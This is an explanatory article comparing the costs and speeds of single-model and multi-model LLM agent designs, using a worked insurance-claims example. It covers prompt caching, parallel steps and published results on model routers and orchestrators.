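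Haiku passes this test against Fable, at $0.10 to Fable's $0.20, but GPT-6 Sol fails it against Astra, at $2 to Astra's $1, even though Sol's list price is 80% lower. If Sol started cold every time, the modular run would cost $0.97, compared with $0.89 for Astra alone.

Routing studies make different assumptions about how long caches last. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) charges the full input price for the whole history whenever the model changes. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) estimates how much of the prompt each model still has cached, including one last used several turns earlier. The second method is closer to how caches work, since calling one model doesn't erase another's cache.

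Keeping the same model to preserve its cache can also raise costs. *Switchcraft* (2026) simulated a policy of keeping the current model when it was still suitable, which raised costs by 7.3% with about the same accuracy. An expensive model with a cache sometimes cost more than a cheap model without one.

All these figures assume that both models need the same number of tokens for the same work, which often isn't true. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 had both the highest cost and the lowest accuracy of the eight models. In the claims example, assuming warm caches, the small model could take about 20 extra full-sized steps before the saving disappeared. Most of the cost of each extra step would come from the large model reading what that step added to the record. Failed attempts also tend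 to cost more than successful ones. For code repairs, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) puts the cost of a failure at 1.3 to 5.4 times that of a success.

Costs also vary between runs of the same agent. In the same experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four attempts at a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. An insurer comparing the two designs would need to run each claim several times, or use many claims, to be sure that a difference of a few cents was real.

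### Giving the small model less to read

A small model extracting a date doesn't need the whole claim file. Suppose each of the 14 routine steps gives a small model 2,000 tokens of short instructions and the relevant document, and adds only the model's 300-token answer to the main record. The large model then reads 17,200 tokens in the final step instead of 27,000.

The run now costs about $0.15 if the large model keeps its cache. The small model needs no cache. If the large model's cache expires before every call, the run costs $0.36, about the same as the monolithic run with a warm cache. Short contexts therefore remove most of the cost risk of routing. With a warm cache, the run costs $0.23 using Fable and Haiku and $0.42 using Astra and Sol.

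Part of this saving comes from the shorter contexts. If the large model did the routine steps in the same short contexts, the task would cost $0.32 with a warm cache for the main record. Shortening the contexts therefore saves about 3 cents, and using a cheaper model in them saves another 18. Without any caching, shortening the contexts alone saves slightly more than using the small model alone. The large model would cost $0.53 with short contexts, compared with $0.56 for two models that both read the whole record.

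The benefit grows with the length of the documents. Suppose the police report is 10,000 tokens long and enters the main record after step 2. The large model reads it once at full price and 17 more times from the cache, for a total of about 11 cents. A small model could read it once and pass on a short extract for less than a cent.

Kumar and Pandey calculate when this kind of hand-over pays for itself. If the extract is very short, the number of steps left in the run must exceed

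$$\frac{\text{small model's input price}}{\text{large model's cached price}}.$$

At the illustrative prices, the ratio is 1, so a hand-over should save money if at least two steps are left. The ratio is 0.5 with Haiku and Fable, and 2 with Sol and Astra. A longer extract or longer instructions would raise the threshold.

In the coding runs Kumar and Pandey studied, however, the median tool result was only 118 to 286 tokens long, depending on the agent and model, so there was little to shorten. Cutting long results with a simple program saved as much as having a small model summarize them. When only the largest results went to the small model, costs rose in two of the four combinations of agent and model, because those results were rare and often came too late in the run. Kumar and Pandey didn't test whether the summaries kept more useful information than the cut versions.

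The number of steps mattered much more. It explained 84% of the variation in cost on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4% for the average size of a tool result. Some of this is automatic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, but it suggests that a builder should look for unnecessary steps before tuning the model at each one. For example, if a program could do the three database lookups in one step, the agent would make two fewer model calls and wouldn't have to reread the text they added at every later step.

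Something also has to choose what goes into the short context. A program can do this for free if the extractor always needs the same document. If the large model has to write 100 tokens of instructions for each of the 14 hand-overs, output costs rise by about 3 cents, even if it writes them all during the planning step. Lost information may be a bigger problem than the added cost. Because the police report is not in the main record, the large model receives only the extracted date and cannot detect that the report contained two.

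### Costs outside the token price

So far, the insurer has rented both models by the token. If it trains and hosts its own specialist model, it pays for the machine whether or not any claims arrive.

At an assumed $2 an hour, a suitable server costs $48 a day. A rented small model costs 2.8 cents per claim when it reads the whole record with a warm cache, so the insurer would need about 1,740 claims a day before its own server was cheaper. Compared with using the large model for everything, the server would break even at about 260 claims a day. Adding a backup server would double both numbers.

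The cost per token also depends on how well the company runs the server. With the same model on the same machine, Mane got about ten times as much usable output from the best of three software setups as from the worst. A company with a poor setup might need several servers for work that one well-configured server could handle.

Storing caches also takes memory. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day's traffic from three deployed applications and found that sessions spent far more time idle, with their state still stored, than running. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, keeping caches for an hour instead of a minute raised the hit rate from 85.4% to 98.6% but needed about seven times as much storage for paused work. A provider includes the cost of this storage in its prices, while a company with its own server has to buy the memory or accept more rereading. Specialists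 that read only short documents mostly avoid the problem because they have little to store.

Building and maintaining the system also costs money. Suppose a modular agent with two rented models needs an extra $30,000 a year of engineering. With warm caches it saves about 15 cents per claim, so the insurer needs roughly 194,000 claims a year to break even. An analyst who forgot about the cache would expect to save 96 cents per claim and break even at about 31,000 claims. Based on that estimate, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would build the system and lose money.

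Retraining a specialist may take only a few hours of computing, but someone has to check the result. If staff review 5,000 extractions at 30 seconds each, the work takes about 42 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs about $1,700, which uses up the savings from nearly 11,000 claims. The insurer would have to repeat the review whenever it retrained the specialist, and perhaps when a garage or police force changed its forms. A monolithic agent also needs testing when its provider replaces the model.

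Testing has to continue once the system is running. Mane warns that a local model's output can get slightly worse after an update, a change in how the software compresses the model, or a move to longer contexts. This decline doesn't produce an error, and the only sign may be that reviewers send more work back. He recommends recording token use, cost and the share of output that reviewers accept unchanged for each group of models.

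Checking the small model's work can cancel the saving if the large model has to read everything the small model read. Mane calls this the "verification tax". For coding, he suggests showing the reviewer only the specification and the change. For a claim, the large model could check the extracted fields against the relevant lines of each document. It would read much less than the full file, but it could miss an important line that the small model hadn't selected.

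## How long each design takes

A small model usually generates text faster than a large one, so giving it the routine steps should make a run shorter as well as cheaper. The time saved depends on how much of the run those steps take up and how long it takes to hand them over.

### What a run spends its time on

When an agent calls a model, its request may have to wait for a free server. The model then reads the input, many tokens at once, and writes the output one token at a time. If the output asks for a tool, the next step can't start until the tool returns a result. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JS²*, calculate the length of a run by adding up these delays over its steps. With model time divided into reading and writing, a run of $K$ steps takes

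$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(q_k + r_k + \frac{o_k}{v_k} + u_k\right).$$

Here $q_k$ is how long step $k$ waits in the queue, $r_k$ the reading time, $o_k$ the number of tokens written, $v_k$ the writing speed in tokens per second, and $u_k$ the tool time. Switching models can change everything in the formula except the tool time.

Models usually take much longer to write text than to read it. Epoch AI measured four 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of about 100,000 delayed the first word of the answer by 0.07 to 0.22 seconds. A model that writes 60 tokens a second produces between 4 and 13 tokens in that time.

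Losing the prompt cache affects the bill much more than the speed. Without a cache, the monolithic claims agent would process 323,000 extra tokens over its 20 steps. At the slowest rate Epoch AI measured, this would add about 7 seconds in total, but it would more than quadruple the bill. In *Don't Break the Cache*, the best caching method for each model shortened the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. With GPT-4o, caching the whole context made the wait 9% longer.

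Reading the prompt matters more for speed in agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that reading took up most of the time in these agents' planning calls, which had very long prompts, and that later steps took longer than earlier ones.

The time spent in the queue depends on how busy the servers are. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the main delay was writing when few tasks were running and queueing when there were many. In one test, they reduced the average time per task from 82.5 to 55.1 seconds, without changing the model, by giving priority to tasks with the fewest steps left.

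The share of time that goes to tools varies widely. *Aragog* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that model calls made up 79.4% of the delay in workflows for coding, database queries and question answering. In *DynAMO* (2026), model calls and orchestration together made up 91% in industrial workflows with simulated tool delays. For coding agents, however, *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model took 40% to 45% of the time, and starting the agent's working environment and running commands took the rest. One automated research agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* spent 90% of its time running experiments.

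Halving the time spent on model calls would therefore shorten runs by about 40% in Dai and colleagues' workflows, by 20% to 22% for the coding agents, and by at most 5% for the research agent.

### The time for the insurance claim

Suppose the large model in the claims agent takes 1.5 seconds to start and then writes 60 tokens a second, while the small model takes 0.4 seconds and writes 200. The starting time covers both queueing and reading. Each step produces 300 tokens, so it takes the large model 6.5 seconds and the small model 1.9. Leaving out tools, the two designs take

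$$20 \times 6.5 = 130 \text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6 \times 6.5 + 14 \times 1.9 \approx 66 \text{ s}.$$

The modular run takes half as long as the monolithic run. It would take at least 39 seconds even if the small model were instant, because the large model still does six steps. If the tools add 30 seconds to both runs, the time saved falls from 50% to 40%.

The 66-second figure is for direct routing, in which a program sends each routine step straight to the small model with instructions written in advance. If the large model has to write a 100-token instruction before each of those 14 steps, it takes another 1.5 seconds to start and 1.7 seconds to write each time. This adds 44 seconds, bringing the run to about 110 seconds and removing most of the saving. If an instruction is longer than 186 tokens, the large model would be quicker doing the step itself.

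The large model could write all 14 instructions during the planning step, which would avoid the extra starts and cut the total to about 89 seconds. But it would have to write them before seeing the documents' contents.

Real models don't always match these illustrative speeds. In late October 2026, *Artificial Analysis' LLM Leaderboard* recorded GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, taking 2 seconds to produce its first token and then writing 58 tokens a second. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, took 0.9 seconds to start and wrote 113 tokens a second. At these speeds, the claims run would take 143 seconds with Astra alone and 93 seconds with both models.

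Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 161 tokens a second, much faster than Luna, but took 7.7 seconds to start even at its low reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, took 2.2 seconds to start and wrote 55 tokens a second. At these speeds, giving Haiku the routine steps would lengthen the run from 152 to 179 seconds, although Haiku is far cheaper. Haiku might start sooner on a step as simple as copying a date, so the insurer would need to time it on its own documents.

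Some small models also write slowly. Qwen3.5 4B, with 4 billion parameters, produced 14 tokens a second on the same leaderboard. The reasoning setting can affect response time more than the choice of model does. Claude Opus 5.5 took 4.7 seconds to produce its first token at the low setting and 644 seconds at the maximum. An insurer that wants to process claims faster could therefore start by lowering the reasoning setting for routine steps, without adding a second model.

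### Running steps at the same time

The formula for $T$ assumes that steps run one after another. If some run in parallel, a step can start once all the results it needs are ready. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, models this by giving each step a finishing time. Leaving out data transfers and waits for a free machine, it is

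$$F_k = t_k + \max_{j \in P(k)} F_j,$$

where $t_k$ is the time step $k$ takes and $P(k)$ is the set of steps whose results it needs. If it needs none, the maximum is zero. The run ends when its last step finishes, so its length is that of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't shorten the run.

In the claims agent, the five extractions don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. The three lookups can then run together, after the extractions because they may need the policy number from the form. The two checks can also run together, and so can the four pieces of paperwork once the agent has set the amount. The six judgement steps still run one at a time.

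When some steps run in parallel, the 20 steps take ten rounds. With the large model doing everything, the run then takes 65 seconds, about the same as the modular run without parallel steps. Combining parallel steps with direct routing to the small model cuts the time to 47 seconds. An insurer that only wants faster claims could get about the same improvement from parallel calls as from a second model.

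Parallel calls cannot use each other's results, so only a later step could detect a mismatch such as the two accident dates.

Many agents can run less of their work in parallel. *SPORK* (2026) reports that on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run alongside the previous call. An agent searching for an answer often can't choose its next search until it has read the results of the last one.

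If the next step needs the results of several parallel calls, it also has to wait for the slowest one. On BrowseComp, a web research test, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Running searches in parallel saves little time when one of them is that slow. On a company's own server, parallel calls may have to queue for the same GPU.

### Algolia's comparison

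The search company Algolia built a monolithic and a distributed agent for online shopping and tested them on 1,499 cases (*Monolithic vs distributed agents*, 2026). The monolithic agent called the tools for product search, recommendations and support questions itself. In the distributed version, an orchestrator passed product requests to one specialist and support questions to another, then combined their answers. Both had access to the same tools.

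| Result | Distributed | Monolithic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality score | 61.1% | 60.3% |
| Cases passed | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Average time | 35.1 s | 13.4 s |
| Average tokens per request | 27,700 | 16,100 |
| Total model cost | $104 | $145 |

The two agents were nearly equal in quality, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The distributed agent took more than two and a half times as long because the orchestrator had to decide where to send the request, wait for a specialist to search, and write an answer from the specialist's reply. The monolithic agent could write its answer directly from the search results.

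In the claims example, delegating a step takes 8.2 seconds if the large model writes a 100-token instruction, the small model does the step, and the large model then writes a 100-token response to the result. The large model would take 6.5 seconds to do the step itself.

The distributed agent used 72% more tokens but cost 28% less, because its specialists ran on a cheaper model and did most of the searching. The stronger model only directed the work and wrote the final answers. The average price per million tokens was about $2.50 for the distributed agent and about $6 for the monolithic agent.

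Algolia found that running the monolithic agent on the cheaper model reduced quality. The cheaper model did well enough as a specialist because the orchestrator gave it a narrower task. Algolia also tried a faster and cheaper distributed version. Its answers were concise and accurately described the products it found, but it found fewer of the right ones.

The distributed agent cost 2.7 cents less per request but took 21.7 seconds longer. A shop with a customer waiting for an answer would probably not accept the delay for that saving, but an insurer processing claims overnight might.

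Algolia tested its own product setting, with two specialists in one domain and one set of tools. It sells search technology for agents, so its advice to give one agent better tools suits its business. But Algolia writes that it had expected the distributed agent to win, and it published the cost figures that favour the distributed design. The experiment changed both the number of contexts and the choice of models, so it can't show how long a modular agent would take if a program routed the steps directly.

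### Choosing a model by server load

A small model can be slower than a large one when many requests are waiting for the small one. Dai and colleagues note that a 70-billion-parameter model on an idle GPU can answer before a 14-billion-parameter model with a full queue. Their system, Aragog, therefore chooses a model for each stage of a workflow just before that stage starts.

When a request arrives, Aragog first uses small classifiers to predict which assignments of models to stages would give an answer as accurate as using the largest model throughout. A workflow with three stages and three available models has 27 possible assignments. Aragog doesn't have to check them all, because replacing a model with a larger one rarely makes the result worse. In one coding workflow, a larger model made the result worse in only 8 of 288 cases.

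Before each stage, a scheduler checks how busy the servers are and chooses among the remaining assignments of models to stages. Once it has chosen a model for a stage, it rules out all assignments that use a different model there. It considers waiting requests together, so it may send a request that can use any model to another model and keep the small one free for a request with fewer options.

Dai and colleagues tested Aragog on five workflows with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They compared it with a system that chose all the models when a request arrived, and with one that used the same model assignment for every request. Unlike Aragog, both had perfect information about which assignments would be accurate.

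| Aragog compared with | Increase in maximum throughput | Reduction in median time at peak load |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing models when each request arrives | 42.8–76.3% | 32.5–71.1% |
| One fixed assignment for all requests | 78.1–217.0% | 60.0–86.1% |

Choosing the models added no net delay because it happened while requests were already queueing, and accuracy stayed within 2% of using the largest model for everything. When few requests were coming in, all three systems took about the same time.

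These gains come from avoiding queues, so they matter most to a company that runs several models on its own busy servers. An insurer renting models by the token can't see the provider's queues, only how long its own calls take. Aragog also needs enough hardware to keep alternatives available. With four GPUs instead of eight, its throughput advantage over choosing models when a request arrives fell from 50% to 28% in one workflow and from 60% to 32% in another.

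*Chimera* (Ni, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks how busy each model is when a task starts, then keeps the task on the chosen model instead of switching at every stage, partly so that the model can reuse its cache. On coding and mathematics tasks of one to four stages, the system was 1.2 to 2.4 times faster on average than the systems it was compared with. Those systems didn't account for the models' different abilities, so the result doesn't show whether staying with one model is better than Aragog's approach.

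A small model can also speed up a large one without taking over any of its steps. In speculative decoding, which Wen and colleagues use in their system, a lightweight drafting mechanism, often a small model, proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This is faster than generating them one at a time if the large model accepts enough of the proposals. It works best when servers have spare computing power. Under heavy load, the extra checking can make the large model slower.

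## How a router chooses the model for each step

For the claims agent, the insurer sorted the 20 steps by hand and gave 14 to the small model. A router is software that makes this choice, usually before the step runs, when nobody yet knows whether the small model would get it right.

### The routing problem

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, write the router's job as an optimization problem. A run consists of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, and the router picks a model $m_t$ for each step $s_t$. If $c(s_t, m_t)$ is what the step then costs, the router should make the total

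$$C = c(s_1, m_1) + c(s_2, m_2) + \cdots + c(s_T, m_T)$$

as small as possible while keeping

$$Q(m_1, \ldots, m_T) \ge Q_{\min}.$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the whole run and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest quality the builder will accept.

The formula adds up the cost of each step, but it leaves out the cache, which makes the price of a step depend on which models ran before it. Quality can't be added up step by step, because each step works on what earlier steps produced. The router therefore can't look at each step alone and choose the cheapest model that does it well enough. The large model can reason correctly about whether the policy covers an accident and still reach the wrong decision because the small model gave it the wrong date. However, a mistake in a field that no later step uses does no harm.

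The only sure way to find the best assignment of models to steps is to try every one. *TwinRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing inside agents, gives the number of runs needed as $n^m$ for $n$ models and $m$ steps. With two models and 20 steps, the claims agent has 1,048,576 possible assignments. Testing them all on a single claim, at 20 cents a run, would cost about $210,000, so practical routers approximate the best assignment instead.

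### From single questions to steps in a run

The simplest router is a fixed rule, such as "all extraction goes to the small model". According to *EvoRoute* (2026), established agent systems typically work this way, with a person choosing a model for each role in advance. A rule costs nothing to run and anyone can read it, but it sends a given step to the same model for every police report.

Two early alternatives came from research on chatbots. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a cascade that sends a question to the cheapest model, scores the answer and moves to a stronger model if the score is too low. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) chooses between a strong and a weak model before either answers. It was trained on data about which chatbot answers people preferred.

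Both methods handle one question at a time, so in an agent they ignore which model did the previous step and how well it did. Researchers now use them mainly as baselines for routers designed for agents, which take more of the run into account. *SWE-Router* (2026), for example, reads the start of a software repair before it chooses a model. It's often unclear from a bug report how hard the bug is to fix. The first few steps of the repair make this clear, because they turn up error messages and show how the files are related. If the router then changes models, it loses the cache.

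### How AgentRouter works

AgentRouter is a trained classifier that assigns each step to one of four price tiers. It uses five features:

- the type of task (planning, reasoning, retrieval, generation, formatting or verification)
- the depth of reasoning, estimated from conditional clauses and cue words such as "compare"
- the number of tool calls the step needs
- the required output format
- how full the model's context window is

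A small neural network turns these features into a probability for each tier and picks the most likely one. Removing the task type reduced the router's accuracy by 12.3 points, more than removing any other feature.

To train the network, Paul and Nandy took 6,250 runs, with about 50,000 steps in total, and had all four tiers do every step. They labelled each step with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the strongest tier's quality. They assumed that the cheapest adequate models had done the earlier steps, so the network learned from the kind of context it would receive in use, where cheap models have written much of the record.

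This shortcut makes labelling practical because an eight-step run needs 32 model calls instead of 65,536 complete runs. However, the labels show only whether a model can handle the output of earlier steps, not how much its own mistakes harm later steps.

The training penalty treats the two kinds of routing mistake differently. With the tiers numbered from 1 (strongest) to 4 (cheapest), it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.3 \sum_t \max\left(0,\; k_{\text{pred}}(s_t) - k_{\text{label}}(s_t)\right)^2.$$

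The first term, cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for a wrong classification. The second applies only if the predicted tier is weaker than the labelled one. It adds 0.3 if the choice is one tier too weak and 2.7 if it is three tiers too weak. The classifier therefore leans towards the stronger model when it is unsure.

As a fallback, an evaluator scores the result after the run, and the strongest model redoes the failed steps if the score is below $Q_{\min}$. Paul and Nandy set $Q_{\min}$ at 97% of the quality they got by using the strongest model for every step.

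In tests on 2,400 new runs of 4 to 12 steps, covering document analysis, coding, research and data analysis, AgentRouter cut costs by 71.8% compared with using GPT-4o for every step, and kept 97.3% of the quality. RouteLLM, applied to each step, cut costs by 31.4% and kept 94.2% of the quality, while a FrugalGPT cascade cut costs by 44.1% and kept 96.8%. AgentRouter's savings were largest on document analysis (76.4%) and smallest on coding (63.8%), where more of the steps needed the strongest model.

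| Tier | Model tested | Price per million output tokens | Share of steps | Routed correctly |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frontier | GPT-4o | $15.00 | 14.2% | 82.1% |
| Mid-range | GPT-4o mini | $2.40 | 21.6% | 76.4% |
| Efficient | Llama 3 70B | $0.88 | 28.9% | 84.7% |
| Minimal | Llama 3 8B | $0.18 | 35.3% | 91.2% |

The router was most accurate on the easiest steps. It sent 17.9% of the steps that needed GPT-4o to a weaker model. That is about 480 steps, or one for every five runs.

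### How far to trust the AgentRouter result

The baseline model, GPT-4o, is old. OpenAI released it in 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Paul and Nandy's prices date from that same month. A developer starting in 2026 would choose among newer models, with different prices and gaps in ability.

The comparison also leaves out the most obvious cheap option, using GPT-4o mini for everything. At the listed output prices, this would save 84%, more than AgentRouter does. It would presumably lower quality, but Paul and Nandy don't report by how much, so we can't tell from the experiment how much quality the router adds over one cheaper model.

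In the tests, the evaluator used the correct answers to decide which runs had failed and needed the fallback. A deployed system wouldn't have those answers. The fallback ran in fewer than 4% of cases, but if it turned most of those from complete failures into ordinary successes, it could account for almost four percentage points of the 97.3%.

In real use, a language model would act as a judge in place of the correct answers. Paul and Nandy write that their overhead figures include this judge, but they report only 4.7 milliseconds per step, or about 37 milliseconds for an average run. That is less than a twentieth of the time GPT-6 Luna takes to produce its first token.

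The router also performed worse on unfamiliar software. Paul and Nandy trained it on agents built with two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. On agents built with a third, AutoGen, routing accuracy dropped by 6% to 9% and the saving fell to 58%. The method also assumes that the list of steps is known or predictable before the run starts. That suits the claims agent, but not a coding agent like Codex, which decides on each step after seeing the result of the last one.

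The example that opens the paper has an arithmetic problem. A document agent takes seven steps, which cost $0.42 in total with a GPT-4-class model. Moving four of them to a small model at $0.03 a step supposedly brings the total to $0.18. If the steps cost the same, each one costs $0.06 with the large model, so the new total is

$$3 \times \$0.06 + 4 \times \$0.03 = \$0.30,$$

a saving of 29% instead of the stated 57%. The $0.18 is what the three remaining large-model steps cost by themselves. It would be about right if the small model were nearly free, as the token prices in the experiment imply, so the mistake may be in the $0.03.

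A more basic limit is that AgentRouter's five features are the same for a police report with two dates as for a report with one, apart from small differences in how full the context is. AgentRouter therefore works much like a fixed rule on the accident-date step.

### Choosing models while planning

A planner that reads the whole request could do better, because it can tell which results other steps will rely on. *Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tests this idea without training a router. Its planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, breaks a request into subtasks. It describes each subtask, lists the others that subtask depends on and assigns it a model tier (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7). It must also justify its choices in writing. A separate Haiku call first picks out simple requests, which go straight to the small model.

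One request was to compare the software licences in a company's contracts with the licences its staff used. The planner gave the two database lookups to Haiku and the comparison, which depended on both, to Sonnet.

A program then runs the subtasks in order. If one fails, the program retries it with the same model up to three times, then once with the next tier up. If that fails too, the program records an empty result and skips the subtasks that depend on it.

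Singh and colleagues built a benchmark of 54 business tasks and ran each one three times. They graded database queries by running them on real databases. They excluded one class of eight tasks from the main results because every method scored zero on it.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus for every subtask | 29.0% | $0.0182 |
| Planner-as-Router | 26.1% | $0.0101 |
| Opus for final subtasks, Haiku for the rest | 25.4% | $0.0127 |
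| Haiku for every subtask | 24.6% | $0.0039 |
| Cascade modelled on FrugalGPT | 23.2% | $0.0113 |

Planner-as-Router cost 44% less than using Opus throughout and scored 2.9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, using Haiku throughout cost 61% less than Planner-as-Router and scored only 1.5 points lower. They rank their method first in accuracy per dollar, but only among four routers with competitive accuracy. That group excludes the Haiku-only setup, which got 2.4 times as much accuracy per dollar as Planner-as-Router.

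A random choice would have done about as well. Using Opus for a randomly chosen 43% of tasks and Haiku for the rest would have the same average cost of $0.0101 and an expected accuracy of 26.5%, slightly above the planner's 26.1%. With so few tasks, the planner might still be better than chance, but these results give no evidence that it is.

The costs exclude the planning call. This doesn't affect the comparison, because all the methods used the same planner, but a builder who sends everything to one model might not need a separate planning call. When the planner wasn't asked to justify its choices, accuracy on one class of tasks fell from 12.5% to zero. That was a loss of only three successes in 24 attempts, so asking for the justification may matter less than it seems. The fourfold rise in cost on those tasks is stronger evidence that it matters.

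Singh and colleagues also report a tentative observation about errors that build on one another. They divide the actual failure rate of a workflow by the rate they would expect if its steps failed independently:

$$\rho = \frac{1 - A_{\text{actual}}}{1 - A_{\text{naive}}}.$$

A $\rho$ above 1 suggests that a mistake in one step makes mistakes in later ones more likely. They found 3.33 for Planner-as-Router and 1.27 for Opus alone, which might mean that cheap models early in a workflow make hidden mistakes that harm later steps. They acknowledge that the evidence is very weak. The first value comes from a pilot with 21 tasks, and the two values cover different tasks. Actual accuracy was almost the same, at 25.0% and 27.8%, so the gap comes almost entirely from predicted accuracy, which was 77.5% for Planner-as-Router and only 43.1% for Opus. If the steps inside a workflow are harder than the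 separate tasks behind the predictions, $\rho$ will be high even if mistakes in one step don't affect later ones.

### Visible and silent failures

Planner-as-Router and cascades both move a step to a stronger model only after something signals a failure. A program can easily detect a missing date, output in the wrong format or a query that a database has rejected, without having the right answer to compare against. But a wrong accident date in the right format passes these checks, so the step never moves to the stronger model.

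Let $e$ be the small model's error rate and $v$ the share of its errors that a check can detect. Even if the large model corrects every step it receives, the remaining error rate is

$$e(1-v).$$

If the small model gets 4% of dates wrong and a quarter of those errors break the format, a cascade would reduce the error rate from 4% to 3%. A better large model wouldn't lower it further, because the other errors don't reach it. Constrained decoding, which forces output into the right format, could raise the error rate. A model that can't find the date may have to write a plausible one instead of something the program would reject.

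Simple checks can still be valuable. *AgentOrch* (2026) tested models that write out a whole workflow before any of it runs, and found that they did better when they could revise the workflow after seeing how it went. For three of the models, revising in response to only the errors that a validator could find before the run gave 75.5% of that improvement. Plans may be easier to check this way than extracted facts, since a validator can detect that a step refers to a missing input but not that a date is wrong.

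A cascade can try to detect silent failures by scoring how likely each answer is to be right. Singh and colleagues' first cascade accepted any answer that came with a confidence value. The models gave no useful values, so the cascade never escalated and behaved like the small model alone. They replaced it with the version in the table above, which used a separate scorer. It cost almost three times as much as Haiku alone and got slightly fewer tasks right.

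The AgentRouter fallback avoided this problem in testing because every failure could be detected by comparing the output with the correct answer. An insurer extracting a date doesn't already have the correct one to compare it with.

### Training an orchestrator on whole runs

Another approach is to train the orchestrator by trial and error on complete runs, rewarding it for the final result. Nobody has to label the right model for each step, and choosing a cheap model lowers the reward if it causes problems in later steps.

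*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to choose which tool or model to call at each step. It could call other models in the same way as it calls a search engine. A failed run received no reward, however cheap it was. A successful run received more if it was cheap and fast and used the tools the user preferred. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices so that the model couldn't simply memorize which one to use. Five of them also wrote NVIDIA's paper in favour of small models.

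They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and on two other benchmarks. The costs and times below are averages over the exam and a set of factual research questions.

| Model in charge | Can call other models | Exam score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 30.2¢ | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 17.8¢ | 13.6 min |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6% | 27.6¢ | 18.3 min |
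| Qwen3-8B, trained | Yes | 37.1% | 9.2¢ | 8.2 min |

The trained orchestrator scored slightly higher than GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost. It is a small model that directs the run and calls larger models when needed, whereas in the claims agent the large model plans and the small one does the routine work.

The table also shows that simply asking a model to delegate can go wrong. GPT-5 scored much lower when it could call other models, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini. The untrained Qwen model instead relied heavily on GPT-5, which was expensive.

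The orchestrator's performance still depends on the models it can call. Its exam score fell to 22.0% with a different set that didn't include GPT-5, although this was the best result any orchestrator got with that set.

In *E³-Orch* (2026), an orchestrator learned during training where the cheaper of two models was good enough. The share of calls it sent to that model rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated world.

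Orchestrators of this kind have also become commercial products. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes one that aims for quality more than savings. The faster version, Fugu, picks a model at each turn. A small added component scores each available model from the orchestrator's internal state, which keeps the delay short because the orchestrator doesn't have to write anything to choose. Sakana first trained Fugu on how often each model solved sample questions, and then on whole coding sessions in which the only feedback was whether the task succeeded.

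On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fugu scored 80.2%, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best single model in its pool. Fugu often switched to Claude Opus 4.8 at difficult points in debugging. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software issues, Fugu scored 59.0%, compared with the 69.2% Anthropic reports for Opus alone. Always choosing Opus would apparently have been better, though Anthropic may have used a different test set-up. The slower Fugu-Ultra, which plans workflows of up to five steps, scored 73.7%.

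### Testing routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers, including those of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, in 14 settings. They used 800 questions in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. For comparison, they chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, picking Opus just often enough to match each router's cost. None of the routers beat the random choice. In 13 of the 14 settings the router did significantly worse, in one case by 10.5 points. The exception was a router trained on Wang and colleagues' own training data.

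Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus and cost 96% less, so a router had little to gain. Many of the commercial routers also sent questions to models that were both weaker and more expensive than an available alternative. Wang and colleagues found that, even with perfect information about how hard each question was, a router using two well-chosen models scored within a point of one using the best possible larger set.

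Another reason has to do with which questions benefit from a stronger model. Write $\theta_1$ for the strong model's ability, $\theta_2$ for the weak model's, and $d$ for the difficulty of a question. In a standard model of test results, the strong model's advantage is

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. The advantage is largest when $d$ is halfway between the two abilities. Both models usually get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong. A router that maximizes accuracy per dollar will therefore send medium questions to the strong model and leave the hardest to the cheap one. Wang and colleagues think users would still want the stronger model to try. In the claims agent, a step that both models would probably get wrong should go to a person.

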